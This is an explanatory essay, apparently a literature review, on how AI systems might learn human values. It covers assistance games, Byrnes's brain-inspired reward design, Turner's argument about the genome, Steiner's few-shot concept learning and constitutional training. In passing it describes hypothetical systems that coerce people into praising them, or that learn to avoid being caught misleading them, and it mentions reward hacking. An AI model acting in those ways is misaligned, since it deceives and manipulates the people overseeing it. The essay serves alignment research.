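Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant could learn a lot from a single correction. In one case it built the walls too high, the person broke one block, and the assistant removed the other blocks at that height.

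These results are good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals. But the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the prior suited them well. We can infer little about how the assistant would treat someone who wanted to build a ship.

### Drives modelled on the brain

Assistance games require a designer to describe the possible rewards and how people act on them. Evolution seems to have shaped human desires with less built in. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, describes a possible design with two learning processes. One learns how the world works, and the other learns what to want from a fixed reward function. He thinks the human reward function makes pain bad, makes food good when we are hungry, and includes several social drives. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of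 Uganda changes only our picture of the world, but trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a new desire.

This approach is attractive because a designer would have relatively little to write. One participant in the forum discussion *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing our innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing an adult's likes and desires would take millions or billions. Nobody has built the kind of system Byrnes describes, so the main evidence comes from people, most of whom grow up to care about others.

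Byrnes is not optimistic. As the second process continues, the system's desires match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes, which he calls over-sculpting. If the reward depends on praise from people, for example, the system may learn to force people to praise it. If learning stops too early, the result may be under-sculpting, where the system is left with the wrong desires, like the CoinRun agent that learned to go right.

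Stopping at the right moment would solve the problem only if the system learned the intended desire first. Byrnes doubts that it would. A system meant to learn not to mislead people might first learn not to get caught misleading them, because people's annoyance when they catch it directly affects its reward.

Byrnes thinks human compassion avoids the problem because the brain learns selectively. He proposes that the brain learns to recognise other people while they are physically present, then uses this knowledge in their absence without updating it. Someone who gets away with harming an absent friend therefore doesn't learn that harming friends is fine. A designer might similarly switch off the learning of desires in situations where the reward is unreliable. Byrnes describes his account as a simplified hypothesis about the brain and doesn't offer it as a full solution.

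### Can genes specify a concept?

It is also unclear whether fixed drives can refer to anything abstract. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner argues that they mostly can't. Genes can connect a circuit to the cells that carry signals from the eye, because those cells are in predictable places. But each brain learns its own concept of death, and nobody can predict which neurons will represent it, so genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes us afraid. People born blind still care about others, even though the functional areas of their brains develop so differently that a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it.

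If Turner is right, human values come from fairly simple drives and a great deal of learning. This would encourage designers, who face the same difficulty with an untrained neural network.

One reply is that evolution didn't have to find the concepts. Animals had bodily systems for regulating things like hunger and danger long before they had a cortex. The cortex learned to predict the signals from these systems, which tied its concepts to them automatically. For example, seeing a dangerous person with a weapon sets off an old bodily fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older systems, but he asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts. He also didn't see how they would make love for family easier to specify.

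Another commenter proposed that genes use simple stand-ins. A newly hatched chick has a circuit that responds to large, moving things nearby, which are almost always its parents. The chick learns to recognise whatever sets off this circuit, and then follows only that. This explanation also predicts known failures, such as chicks imprinting on a human or even a glider. Turner replied that parents are visible, so imprinting doesn't show how genes could refer to something that isn't, such as being cheated. This seems right, but imprinting still shows how a crude innate signal and a little early experience can produce a precise goal.

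Even if infants were born with expectations about other people's goals, those expectations would not give them goals of their own, because an infant can expect a person to want a ball without wanting the ball herself.

Designers can also look inside a network after training, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, whereas evolution could not. Byrnes once proposed using this ability to find a system's concept of human flourishing and make it a very strong desire. He has since become more pessimistic, because concepts change as a system learns. Two things that always occurred together in training may occur separately in a new situation, and the old concept doesn't determine which of them the system should pursue.

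### Could examples teach right from wrong?

In a 2018 forum post, *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?*, Charlie Steiner discussed whether a learner could get the concept of good from examples. In the post's design, the system would first learn a model of the world without labels. It would then use a few labelled examples to classify possible futures as good or not, and choose actions that led to futures it classified as strongly good.

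In *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, Steiner (2019) explains that he gave up on this approach because many other concepts fit the examples about as well as the intended one. More examples may not help if the system can do things that nobody thought to include. *Communicating concepts in value learning* gives the hypothetical example of a brilliant engineering system that is shown millions of acceptable and unacceptable burritos. The examples still can't cover most of what the system could make, such as a burrito containing a poison that nobody has invented yet.

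Steiner's first remedy was a better prior. He pointed out that we could teach an ancient Roman to pick out horses with a few gestures and some broken Latin, but would need a long lesson to teach him to recognise potassium-40. The Roman already has a short code for horses. A system with short codes for the concepts people find obvious would need few examples to identify one of them.

Even with an excellent prior, a system can learn the wrong concept if that concept fits the data better. People make mistakes when they label examples, so the concept that best fits their labels is "whatever these people would call good". Suppose the intended concept takes 12 bits to describe and this rival takes 40. Before any labels are seen, a simplicity prior makes the intended concept about 270 million times more likely. If people mislabel 1% of the examples and the rival predicts even the mistakes, each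 mistake multiplies the rival's odds by 100 and each correct label multiplies them by about 1.01. The rival becomes more likely than the intended concept after roughly 350 examples. After only 20, the intended concept is almost certainly still much more likely. A small number of examples can therefore be safer than a large one, as long as the prior favours the right concept.

Steiner then tried treating the examples as one player's moves in a cooperative game. If someone shows the system real strawberries and leaves out convincing plastic ones, her choice suggests that plastic doesn't count. To use this hint, the system has to know that it is playing with a person rather than with the process that produces the labels. Telling it this requires picking out "a person" in its model of the world, which is the same problem again. Steiner also came to doubt that a detailed model of a person would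 contain any one thing we could call her values, since what people judge to be good depends on the context.

### Principles in ordinary language

Pretrained language models have changed this argument because they already have something like the Roman's short codes. A designer can write "be honest" and leave the model to interpret it. In one common method, a model compares pairs of answers against written principles, and its judgements replace some of the human comparisons in training. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly in this way and calls the principles a constitution. The designer writes the principles, the model learns what the words mean during pretraining, and training on the judged answers determines how much the principles affect its behaviour.

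Recent experiments suggest that a short statement of principles affects a model's behavior less than the text the model has already learned from. Tice and colleagues trained small models and found that adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining cut misaligned choices by 25 percentage points. Telling the resulting model to be helpful, honest and harmless changed the rate of misaligned choices by only about 4 points.

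Explanations can also help. In an Anthropic experiment, documents about reward hacking kept the hacking from leading to wider misalignment, though Anthropic was reporting on its own models. But a model can also learn more than it was instructed to, as GPT-4.1 did when Dubiński and colleagues told it to answer trivia wrongly.

None of these tests shows how a principle would apply in a situation unlike anything in the training text, and Byrnes's main objection concerns such situations. When a person asks whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, she consults her own sense of what is good, so the phrase seems to her to apply sensibly to anything. An AI system has only the associations it has learned, and it can't check them against such a sense unless its designers also give it something like human social instincts.

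A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that Claude models can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations, and that their moral intuitions come from pretraining, from what people have written about morality, and from training on the constitution. The commenter also argued that much of human morality comes from culture rather than instinct. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves without objecting to slavery, so instinct was evidently not enough to make them object. If people learned to object through argument and culture, a system trained on those arguments might learn to object too.

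Byrnes anticipates part of this reply in his post. The internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so even a bizarre scenario may be familiar to a language model. A fairer test would use a moral question that first arose after the model's training cutoff. Even then, a good answer would show only that the model can apply the concept. A developer would have to test separately whether the model acts on it.

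### Are preferences the right target?

Most of these proposals try to find out what people want and then provide it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this aim, arguing that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values, and that a single reward function can't always represent those preferences.

Suppose someone can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician. If she valued the two equally, an extra £100 a year for nursing would decide it. It probably wouldn't, so she neither values them equally nor prefers one. A reward function can't express this because it has to give each option a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one alternative, which is to give each option a range. If nursing is worth between 5 and 9 and music between 4 and 10, adding 0.1 to nursing's range doesn't decide between them. They consider ordinary reward learning suitable for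 narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference can be a bad reason to act. If a user wants to humiliate a coworker, an assistant that matches her preferences will help, and inferring those preferences more accurately doesn't solve the problem. They would instead align each system with standards for its role. A general assistant would try to be a good assistant, which includes refusing some requests. They would have the people affected by a system agree on its standards, and would expect these to differ between systems.

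A defender of preferences could reply that the colleague's preferences count too, and that adding up everyone's preferences would rule out the request. Zhi-Xuan et al. answer that the total can fail to reflect what is acceptable, and that nobody could calculate which action would maximize it. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't claim to be decisive.

Role standards would not remove the need for a prior over goals. A good waiter still has to work out whether a customer wants tea or coffee. The waiter also needs expectations about which requests to refuse, and customers' orders provide little evidence about that.
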